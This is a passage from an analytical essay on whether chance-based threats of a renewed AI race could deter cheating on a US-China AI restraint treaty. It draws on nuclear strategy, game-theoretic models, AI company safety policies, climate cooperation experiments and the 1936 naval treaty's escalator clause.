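They think the threat can still be believable when a human being keeps full authority over it, because chance also enters through the person deciding. Leaders under pressure have little time and rely on fast, intuitive judgment. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them cautious. The wish for revenge can outweigh any calculation of what revenge would achieve. A leader may not know beforehand how they will react to an attack or a humiliation, and the opponent can't know either.

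Diplomats have sometimes deliberately raised the fear that their leaders will act out of anger. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Henry Kissinger warned that the United States would not accept Soviet troops in the region. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, answered that in Moscow "they have become so angry, they want troops." He was giving the Americans a reason to fear that anger would lead Moscow to send troops when Soviet interests alone might not have.

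But anger is hard to fake. Under what he called his "madman theory", President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was so obsessed with communism that he might use nuclear weapons. In October 1969 he sent eighteen bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons toward Soviet airspace. The North Vietnamese thought he was calculating and only pretending, and they could see that he was gradually withdrawing American troops. Convincing them would have created another problem, because nobody can rely on a madman to stop once they have given way.

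Like Schelling, Pauly and McDermott also count people the leader doesn't control as a source of chance. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force told Arthur Harris, who commanded its bombers, to concentrate on German oil and transport. Harris kept bombing cities, and in October only 6% of his bomb tonnage fell on oil targets.

Under an AI restraint agreement, a prime minister who learned of a breach might well order the laboratories back to full speed in a rage. The worked example leaves out this risk, which gives a government that cheats something to worry about. But the two governments could still call off the race once tempers had cooled. The risk of an angry response would deter cheating more if the response were quick and irreversible, such as an attack on a data centre.

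### Whether the other side notices

In a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), several scholars doubted that threats which leave something to chance achieve much. Marika Landau-Wells pointed out that the number of ways a leader could lose control doesn't matter if the opponent can't imagine them.

Joshua Rovner was even more sceptical. He argued that leaders tend to overestimate how united and disciplined their adversaries are, a bias that Pauly and McDermott also describe, so they are likely to read an accident as deliberate and unlikely to worry that the other side might have one. He added that a vague threat can look like a lack of resolve, because a resolved government would say plainly what it intended to do. He found it hard to name cases in which such threats had worked, or any in which they had led to nuclear war. In nearly eight decades,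 leaders who were aggressive with conventional weapons had drawn back whenever the nuclear option came up. He suggested that such threats may be neither very useful nor very dangerous.

Pauly and McDermott answered that they agreed in principle but thought the net effect was still unclear. That seems fair, since a threat that works silently leaves little evidence. Still, Rovner's argument about discipline is a serious problem for an AI agreement between the United States and China. If each government assumes that the other firmly controls its companies and ministries, neither will much fear that a breach could start a race that the other's leaders didn't want.

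The roundtable also covers Trachtenberg's later work on July 1914, the standard example of leaders losing control. He found that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, could still have acted but gave up after weeks of exhausting negotiation, which Trachtenberg called an "abdication of control". To the threatened country, a leader who has stopped trying to prevent a war may be as dangerous as one who cannot prevent it, but no government could promise in advance that its leader would give up at the right moment.

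### When more danger weakens the threat

Even if unintended escalation is a real possibility, a higher risk of it does not necessarily deter better. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, assumes the risk exists and models how it affects a defender who holds something that a challenger wants. The defender first decides how strong a conventional force to deploy. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender either gives way or fights. A war can end in victory for either side, or in a nuclear exchange that neither intended.

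The two kinds of ending compete over time. While the war lasts, a nuclear exchange arrives at a rate n. A conventional ending arrives at the rate α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war and α sets how quickly such wars finish. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is therefore:

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

The chance of a nuclear exchange is highest when p is one half, because evenly matched armies fight the longest, which leaves the most time for accidents. With invented values of 0.4 for n and 1 for α, an even war has about a 9% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the chance of an exchange is about 3.5%.

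In this model, deterrence works only if the defender is willing to fight and the challenger prefers to stay away. Nuclear danger makes war worse for both, so it discourages the challenger but also makes the defender less willing to fight. Whether it strengthens deterrence overall depends on what was preventing deterrence in the first place.

To illustrate both cases with more invented numbers, let α be 1 again, let fighting cost each side 2 per unit of time, and let the nuclear danger add an expected cost of 0.5. If the prize is worth only 0.8 to each side, the difficulty is the defender's willingness to fight. Without the nuclear danger, the defender needs a 60% chance of winning before it will fight. With the danger it needs 68%, so it has to deploy more force to be believed. If the prize is worth 1.5 to each side, the defender is willing enough to fight, and the difficulty is an eager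 challenger. The nuclear danger then reduces the force needed to deter the challenger from one that would win 75% of the time to one that would win 60% of the time.

Schram suggests that nuclear danger reduced the effort needed for deterrence in West Germany, which both superpowers valued highly. Using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam might have had the opposite effect, by forcing the United States to commit still more troops before the war seemed worth its risks.

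The victim in the running example resembles the reluctant defender, so extra danger helps it only if the choice is already out of its control.

Schram's other main finding is that a state that expects to fight has a reason to finish quickly, and may use overwhelming force to do so, because danger accumulates with time. In Powell's 2015 model, by contrast, larger forces always add to the nuclear risk, so states hold back, as India and Pakistan did in the Kargil War of 1999. Schram offers two cases that fit his model better. In November 1956 the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops against the Hungarian revolution and crushed it in eight days. When his son asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev replied that "everything happened so quickly that possibly they simply did not have ...". In 2019 India sent at least 40,000 more soldiers and police into Kashmir as it ended the region's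 autonomy, which left Pakistan with few ways to respond.

Both cases are consistent with the model, but neither is strong evidence for it. Governments have many reasons to end a revolt quickly, as Schram acknowledges, and records of the Indian cabinet's deliberations are not available. The model's accident rate is also assumed, not measured, so the model cannot be used to answer Pauly and McDermott's question about whether leaders lose control. The model also does not cover the Cuban missile crisis, where the danger arose without a conventional war.

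The two models also differ on how a resolute state can prove its resolve. In Powell's model, raising the nuclear risk harms a state only if war breaks out, so a bluffer can do it too, and a resolute state can distinguish itself only by sometimes going to war. In Schram's model, troops cost money in peacetime, so a resolute state can prove itself without fighting by deploying more of them than a bluffer would pay for. Laboratories kept ready to resume an AI race might send the same kind of signal if they were expensive enough and the other side could see them.

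The finding about speed is less encouraging for an AI agreement. If the chance of a race grew with every week a breach lasted, a cheat would have good reason to keep the breach short by putting as many chips as it could find into one forbidden training run and finishing before anyone could react.

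## Whether a renewed AI race would start by itself, and whether it would hurt the cheat

A threat to race can work through chance only if a breach might start the race without the victim's government deciding to start it. The cheat must also expect the race to hurt it. Nuclear strategists could assume this about war, because hardly anyone expected to come out ahead in an all-out nuclear exchange. But a state that cheats on an AI restraint agreement might expect to win the race it sets off.

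### How a race could restart without a decision

Newspapers might report a large undeclared data centre in the rival country. If the home government had confirmed nothing and wanted everyone at home to keep to the limits, we could only infer what would happen next.

AI companies would probably react first. They could prepare without breaking any rule by hiring researchers, reserving chips and electricity, and running small experiments for a large model they aren't yet allowed to train. A company that didn't believe the news reports might still prepare because it would expect its domestic competitors to do so.

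Investors would then ask why a firm they had paid billions for was not advancing. Legislators would hold hearings, and some would propose repealing the law that put the limits into effect. Security agencies, whose job is to prepare for bad cases, might begin classified projects as a hedge. Those projects would be the hardest part for a president to track and would look the most like cheating to the other country, whose own companies and agencies would start to prepare as well. After some months, there might be little restraint left for the agreement to protect, even though neither cabinet had voted to leave it.

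A race that began this way would count as chance in Schelling's sense. The pressure to race is also real today. The heads of rival AI companies called for restraint in September 2026, but in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

### What company safety policies suggest

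AI companies have already faced a small version of this problem. Several have promised in published safety policies to hold back under certain conditions, at some disadvantage to themselves, without knowing whether their competitors will do the same.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this pledge in a new version of the policy that replaced the old one on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

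The old promise was weaker than it sounded. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also said that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar clause, which allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

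Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on December 2. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The policy gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

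An appendix adds promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay as needed until it matches their overall reduction of risk |
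| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table contains no promise for cases where a close competitor is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. The first promise also lapses when the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. A convincing rumour about a competitor could change that belief, even if the rumour was false.

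This is roughly how a suspected breach could loosen restraint across an industry. But the case fits the theory badly in one respect, because Anthropic gave up its commitment over trouble it only expected. Its policy says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses and the others rush ahead, "has not yet arisen". If companies loosen their limits on expectation alone, a race may start even when nobody has cheated. The threat deters cheating only to the extent that a breach makes a race more likely.

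Companies can also hold back alone. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks an opposite pressure can counteract it. When recruits choose a company for its safety practices, he writes, competitors become more interested in those practices. Still, a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than years under a cap, and a company can keep developing a model while delaying its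 release.

### Whether governments could stop it

Company policies are voluntary, but an AI restraint agreement would presumably bind companies by law, and a government that wanted to keep it could fine them, cut off their electricity or seize their chips. A company also needs months to assemble the chips for a large training run, so the two leaders would have plenty of time to talk. A general in a nuclear crisis may have only minutes to interpret a radar signal, and could misjudge it.

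Competitive pressure is therefore a weaker source of chance than a nuclear alert. It makes restraint politically difficult but rarely impossible. Pauly and McDermott object that somebody always has to choose. Their objection is stronger here than in the Cuban missile crisis, because many people would have to keep choosing to race for a long time.

Much would depend on how badly the leaders wanted to save the agreement. Before the September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi both seemed uninterested in a slowdown, and perhaps even hostile to it (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). A leader who had accepted limits reluctantly might let the companies do as they liked at the first serious sign of cheating. The uncertainty would then be as much about the leader's motives as about events, and Schelling thought uncertainty about motives was less useful.

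Chinese officials may also find the threat more believable than American officials do. They can read American companies' safety policies, including the clauses about competitors, and can watch Congress argue in public. American officials have less evidence about China and may assume that Beijing can simply order its companies to stop. If so, American cheating would be just as dangerous, but fear of a Chinese race would do less to prevent it.

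### How much a race has to hurt

Suppose, though, that a breach really could start a race. The lowest chance that deters is 1/(1 + X), and the running example simply assumed that X, the cheat's loss from a race, was 9. Other values give very different results:

| Cheat's loss from a race (X) | Chance of a race needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 99 | Over 1% |
| 9 | Over 10% |
| 4 | Over 20% |
| 1 | Over 50% |
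| 0.25 | Over 80% |
| 0 or less | No chance is high enough |

In the running example, the victim will accept a risk of at most 20%, so a threat is worth making only if X is above 4. If the cheat expected to lose only three times what it hoped to gain, it would take a risk of more than 25% to deter it, which is more than the victim will accept.

If X is 0, a race leaves the cheat as well off as complying would, so even the certainty of a race would not deter it. If X is negative, the cheat would rather race than comply. Such a state might still sign the agreement, because the limits would hold back its rival while it prepared. It would then gain from cheating whether or not a race followed.

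X can also change after the signing. A state will rate its chances in a race higher if it discovers a much better training method or has already cheated for a year without being caught. The longer a state runs a secret project, the less it has to fear from the race that might start if the project is detected.

### Why a shared catastrophe might not restrain racers

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the size of a catastrophe that would hit everybody may have no effect on the decision to race. A race that could end in such a catastrophe may therefore not have a very large X. The paper is a revised version of *The Suicide Region* (December 2025).

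Tan models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability a, the AI stays under control and the first state wins a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. In the winner-takes-all case, where the second state gets no share of the prize, a state can expect:

Deploying first: aV − (1 − a)D − I

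Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − a)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − a)D, appears in both lines. It cancels when the state compares them, so the state deploys first whenever aV is greater than I.

In an invented example, the chance of keeping control is 50%, the prize is 100, the catastrophe is 200 and the cost is 10. Deploying first is worth −60 and waiting is worth −100, so the state deploys, though it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed. If the catastrophe is ten times larger, the values become −960 and −1,000, and deploying first is still better by 40.

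Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". A state in this region deploys to stop its rival from winning, even though deployment has a negative expected value. The region covers every prize between 20 and 220 with the first set of numbers, and between 20 and 2,020 with the larger catastrophe, so states race against their own interests in more cases when the danger is greater. The Lowy Institute published a plain-language version of the argument, in which the risk of ruin becomes a fixed condition of the game and each state ignores it.

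The result depends on what happens if a state waits. Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of losing control, so waiting protects nobody. Nuclear deterrence is different in the model because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the state has to wait.

We can see how much this assumption matters by relaxing it. Suppose that, if one state waits, the rival deploys only with probability q, and that both get 0 if nobody deploys. Deploying first is now better only if:

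aV − I > (1 − q)(1 − a)D

When q is 1, the state is sure its rival will deploy, so the right-hand side is 0 and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision, as in Tan's model. When q is lower, the state has some hope of mutual restraint, and a larger catastrophe makes it less willing to deploy. With a catastrophe of 200, it deploys only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do so. With a catastrophe of 2,000, that threshold rises to 96%.

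Tan similarly distinguishes this model from one that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon published at RAND, an American research organisation, in 2025. They found that states could sustain cooperation if the harm from losing control exceeded the advantage of moving first. Their model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's covers a race already under way. An AI restraint agreement would try to keep states from starting a race. Evidence of cheating could start one by raising each side's estimate of q, and states would then find it hard to stop.

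That helps the threat in one way, because a race that neither side dares to leave first would be hard to call off. But the same reasoning can make X small, because X counts only what a cheat loses by racing instead of complying. If the cheat is convinced the agreement will eventually collapse, it expects to face the danger of lost control whether it cheats or not, so that danger no longer gives it a reason to comply.

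Tan adds a case in which more danger encourages a race. Suppose a state thinks it has a 60% chance of keeping control of its own AI but that its rival has only a 50% chance. Deploying first then seems to reduce the risk for everyone. Tan calls this added benefit the "saviour premium". Here it equals a tenth of D, so it rises from 20 to 200 when the catastrophe grows from 200 to 2,000. Both states can believe that they are the safer one.

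Better inspection would not remove the problem. Each state can be careful if inspectors confirm that its rival is years away, but if they find that the rival is nearly ready, the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses for good. Tan suggests sharing the prize, because a state that would get half of it by coming second has nothing to gain by going first.

### The argument that states would prefer restraint

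Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from beliefs much like Tan's and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Advocates of a race assume that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at almost every mental task) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow.

An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its own makers if they lost control of it. It would give them a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too quickly for other states to catch up, and such quick growth would leave the least time to develop methods of control. A race might also provoke a war. Whoever controlled the system would have overwhelming power at home, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman are thinking of American democracy,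 but the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party would not want an official to command such a system either.

They conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever the other did. Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two figures, which contradicts the accompanying description.)

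These numbers show why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspection would be good enough. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so each state would need only modest confidence that the other is holding back.

But the answer depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above 50%. If it were 12, racing would be better however much the states trusted each other. The running example matches this last case, since the tempted state prefers an unpunished breach to compliance. If Katzke and Futerman are right, an AI restraint agreement hardly needs a threat, and they suggest that the fear of conflict might be enough to enforce one.

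They also give an example of why a state might race despite the danger. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it regards a Chinese success as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. If an agreement lowered the chance of China building it to 5%, the United States would hold back. News of a suspected Chinese project could then raise that chance to 20% again, and American leaders who had sincerely wanted restraint would choose to race.

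In Tan's model, a state assumes that its rival will deploy, whereas Katzke and Futerman treat the rival's choice as one an agreement can influence. Evidence about China helps show which view is more accurate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, American leaders who assume that China will race regardless may be creating the situation that Tan describes.

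### What each side has to believe

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: falling behind, setting off a war, and losing control of AI. Leaving war aside, a cheat's X depends largely on how likely it thinks it is to win the race, and how likely it thinks everyone is to lose control of AI.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that winning the race while keeping control of its AI is worth 5 to the cheat, losing to a rival that keeps control is worth −10, and a loss of control is worth −50. One unit is still the gain the cheat hoped for from an unpunished breach.

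| Chance of winning, if someone keeps control | Chance that control is lost | X | Chance of a race needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 12 | About 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.4 | About 11% |
| 50% | 2% | 3.45 | About 22% |
| 80% | 2% | −0.96 | None is high enough |

In the top row, for example, control holds 80% of the time, and the cheat then gets −2.5 on average. The other 20% of the time it gets −50, so its expected payoff is −12.

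Only the first two rows fall under the victim's ceiling of 20%. With these payoffs, the victim can deter a cheat that takes loss of control seriously, even if the cheat is confident of winning. Deterring a cheat that dismisses the danger would require exceeding the ceiling, even if the cheat thinks the race is a toss-up. If such a cheat is instead confident of winning, the threat is useless.

Katzke and Futerman would reply that the bottom row is barely coherent, because an AI powerful enough to make winning so valuable would also be hard to control. They may be right, but a threat's effect depends on what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They also quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which assumes that somebody wins the race. Experts disagree too. In a 2023 survey that Rendall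 and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50% or more, so most put it lower.

Someone can worry about AI and still have a low X. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that it is possible to build AI safely. A person who believes both would think it terrible to lose a race but possible to survive running one. Amodei still argues for slowing down, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

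A victim that expects to win the race and keep control may race willingly, so the threat that leaves something to chance is most useful when both governments fear the race. But governments that fear the race also have the most reason to keep the agreement without being threatened, and to call off a race that starts by accident.

A severe and public AI accident might raise X by persuading leaders that control is difficult. Tan doubts that it would slow a race already under way, because a larger D still cancels out. It might speed the race up if each state blamed the other's carelessness and trusted its own methods. Before a race, while both sides still expect restraint, the same accident should make cheating less attractive.

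### Doubt about the line and doubt about what follows

A state considering a breach may not know how far it can go before something bad happens, or it may know exactly where the line is but not what will happen if it crosses it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared these two kinds of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), a laboratory experiment about dangerous climate change.

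In the experiment, 400 students played for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The players could propose targets and pledge contributions beforehand, but nothing forced them to keep their word.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. Others knew the threshold, but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. A third set knew the loss, but knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and a fourth knew neither exactly. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and the groups were almost sure to suffer the loss.

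The payoffs explain why. At a known threshold of 150, each player's fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If a player holds back even one, everyone can lose €15, including that player. Not knowing whether the loss will be €10 or €20 changes little, because the average is still €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one chip saves the player €1 and raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That added risk costs the player €0.15 on average, and the player also gives up the chip's return of €0.05. Each player therefore has a reason to hold back a little, which leaves the group's total far too low.

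In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of a dividing line. The payoffs above imply that this line is at a range of about 16 chips. If the range is narrower, each expensive chip reduces the risk enough to be worth its price to the player who buys it.

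In both experiments, missing the threshold always brought some loss, whereas most breaches under Schelling's threat would bring no disaster. An earlier experiment comes closer to his threat. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40 and asked the group to pay in a total of €120, or €20 per person, over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the version, of losing whatever they had left.

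A player who paid a fair share kept €20. One who paid nothing kept €40 if disaster didn't strike and nothing if it did. Compared with paying, the possible gain and loss were both €20, so X was 1 and the risk had to be above 50% to deter. Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. The failures at the lower risks fit Schelling's formula, but those at 90% suggest that people may not cooperate even when the threat is large enough in theory. However, each group had six students to coordinate, while an agreement between two governments has only two parties.

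The players were students playing for small sums, and the rules of the game, not a rival's reaction, caused the disaster. Still, the results suggest that an AI restraint agreement should define a breach as clearly as possible. A cap on the computing power used in a training run is clearer than a ban on "dangerous capabilities", but even a cap leaves questions, such as whether further training of an existing model counts as a new run.

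The results also show a weakness in Schelling's picture of a slope. On a slope that steepens gradually, the first steps are nearly safe, like holding back one chip when the threshold is uncertain. A state will take each step whose benefit outweighs the added risk. To deter small breaches, the risk would have to jump as soon as a state crossed the line, so that even a slightly oversized training run carried a noticeable chance of a race. Negotiators can write a precise cap into a treaty, but they can't fix how much cheating would provoke the companies, investors and security agencies into racing. A cautious cheat could therefore keep its breaches too small to start a race.

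## Automatic triggers that would restart the race

Competition alone might not restart a race after a breach, so governments could try to build something that would. Schelling imagined the ideal device for a nuclear threat, a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if the wrong number comes up, the box provokes a general war. The threatener tells the Russians the exact odds and shows them that nobody can stop the box until they comply. The Russians don't have to wonder whether the threatener would choose war, because the threatener will never face that choice.

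Schelling also imagined a European country with a small nuclear force that wants Soviet troops to leave Hungary. Each day it sends a missile over the Soviet Union carrying a warhead that may go off at random along the way. This creates a daily risk, as the box does, but the country has to send each missile itself, so Moscow can hope that it will lose its nerve. The box leaves no such hope, so Schelling thought a more automatic device might be less dangerous, because the enemy would have less reason to test the threatener's nerve and prolong the risk.

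The chance on each spin has to be low so that the other side has time to comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a similar box would restart an AI race. It starts spinning when a forbidden training run begins and stops when the run does. Over a 90-day run, a daily chance of 0.12% adds up to just over 10%, enough to deter the cheat in the running example. A cheat that gave up after ten days would have faced a risk of only 1.2%. If the daily chance were 2%, the risk over those ten days would be 18%, and the race might well restart before the cheat could shut everything down.

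But a given daily risk suits only one length of run. At 0.12% a day, a cheat that could finish in 30 days would face a risk of about 3.5%, too little to deter it. Tripling the daily risk would deter the 30-day run, but a cheat that nothing could deter would then expose the victim to a risk of about 28% over 90 days, above the 20% ceiling on threats worth making. A single random draw at the moment of the breach would carry the same risk however long the run took, but the cheat would have no reason to stop afterward.

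A box that nobody can stop would also run after a mistaken report of cheating, so governments might settle for something less automatic.

### Who can stop a trigger

Automatic triggers come in three designs: a device that nobody can stop, a rule that acts unless someone blocks it, and a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

The Soviet Union came closest to building the unstoppable device, with a system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the system, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a bunker. Three officers there would then fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles (Bulletin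 of the Atomic Scientists, *Strangelove redux*, 2019). People therefore still controlled both activation and launch. The Soviet government also kept the system secret during the Cold War, which would have limited its power to deter, as the title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove* points out about a fictional doomsday machine.

A rule that takes effect unless someone blocks it would be easier to write into a treaty. For instance, all limits on AI might end 60 days after inspectors report a breach, unless the parties vote to keep them. The victim would block this if it could do so alone or with the cheater. The rule therefore threatens the cheater only if blocking it also requires the consent of someone else who might refuse.

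Requiring several people's consent can work much like a roulette wheel. Suppose that after a breach, the parties can keep the limits only if five governments all agree, and each would agree 97% of the time, independently of the others. All five would agree about 86% of the time, so a breach would carry a 14% chance of ending the limits, which is between the 10% floor and the 20% ceiling in the running example. But a cheat could study the governments' motives and offer them favours, and no treaty can fix their chance of agreeing at 97%. The two rivals could also let the limits formally lapse and continue to observe them.

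The limits could be set to lapse every January unless both countries' legislatures renewed them. The victim of a breach could then punish its rival by letting the date pass, but it would still prefer to renew, so the threat would have to come from the difficulty of renewing. If renewal required two-thirds of the US Senate, for example, 34 angry senators could end the agreement against the president's wishes. But the agreement could also lapse in years when nobody had cheated. If renewal failed 5% of the time in a quiet year and 20% of the time after a breach, only the 15-point difference would deter cheating.

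### The naval escalator clause

The United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) in London to restrain competition in warships. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at a calibre of 14 inches. Japan and Italy had joined an earlier treaty, signed in Washington in 1922, but stayed out of this one. Norman Davis, who headed the American delegation, called their absence regrettable but unavoidable (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). The negotiators prepared for that absence with two triggers, one for guns alone and one for both guns and tonnage.

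The trigger for guns required no accusation or vote. If any of the Washington powers had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. According to a 1937 telegram in the files of the U.S. State Department, Britain planned to press Japan to accept the limit, and to ask it to do nothing that would make other powers invoke the escalator clause and so bring down the whole treaty system. Japan did not accept, and the limit rose. The new limit allowed bigger guns but did not require anyone to build them. The United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships, while Britain kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered.

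The escalator clause, Article 25, left much more to governments. It applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits. Any party could then notify the others of what it wanted to build and why. All the parties had to consult and try to keep departures from the limits as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, each party could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required, unless they had agreed otherwise. No party could veto another's decision to do so.

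On February 5, 1938, the three governments asked Japan what it was building. Britain wanted an answer by February 20, according to *TEXT OF NOTES*, a New Zealand newspaper report. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Japan had refused on February 12 to give either the information or the assurances (Hansard, 1938). Japan argued that exchanging information would not help fair disarmament unless the total size of fleets was limited. It also considered secrecy essential for the weaker navy, according to *NAVY STRENGTH*, another newspaper report.

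Japan had refused to give the three governments information, but they had no proof of an oversized ship. On March 8 the US secretary of state, Hull (1938), told his embassy in London in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one. He admitted that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection", but wanted to use it anyway because Japan's refusal affected American security. He also opposed setting any new upper limit on battleship size. A note in the telegram's margin reads "OK F.D.R.", with the initials of President Franklin Roosevelt.

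Japan had already had a chance to stop the process. A week earlier, the American chargé d'affaires in London reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the Japanese ambassador had, on his own initiative, asked the British what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The British suggested that Japan declare that it had built nothing over the limits and had no present intention of doing so, give its maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and warn the others of any change. But British officials thought it was probably better to invoke the clause at once and talk during the three months' wait. The French representative said that his government had been unable to confirm that Japan was building oversized ships, and he warned of grave consequences for France if the treaty collapsed.

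By April 1, Britain and the United States had given notice. France would not follow unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, according to *NAVAL FORCE*, a newspaper report from that week. Japan did not intend to reply, the Evening Post's *JAPAN NOT REPLYING* (1938) reported. The three treaty powers agreed on new terms at the end of June, as the U.S. State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938* documents. Their new ceiling was 45,000 tons. The Navy General Board, a naval history site, points out that this increase took separate diplomacy, though readers often mistake it for an automatic one like the increase for guns.

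Their suspicion was correct. In November 1937, Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. According to a telegram in the U.S. State Department files, naval attachés in Tokyo had predicted in 1936 that Japan might build ships of 50,000 tons, about 14,000 tons less than the *Yamato*.

The clause evidently failed to deter Japan, which had decided it would do better without limits. In the running example, Japan corresponds to a cheat whose X is close to zero or negative. The request for assurances may even have made matters worse. *DETAILS REFUSED*, a newspaper report on the Japanese reply, quotes naval circles in Tokyo describing the request as an affront that had hardened previously moderate officers. American officials took the refusal as a challenge to an unlimited building race. The clause did help contain the damage among the parties, because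 three months of talks replaced a right to build ships of any size with a ceiling 29% higher than before. It is impossible to tell how long that ceiling would have lasted, since war broke out in Europe in September 1939 and the treaty allowed a party at war to suspend its limits.

Japan had not signed the treaty and so had not cheated on it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a third country that raced while two rivals held back. Those rivals might want a similar clause, so that they could respond to the outsider without ending their limits on each other.

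### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

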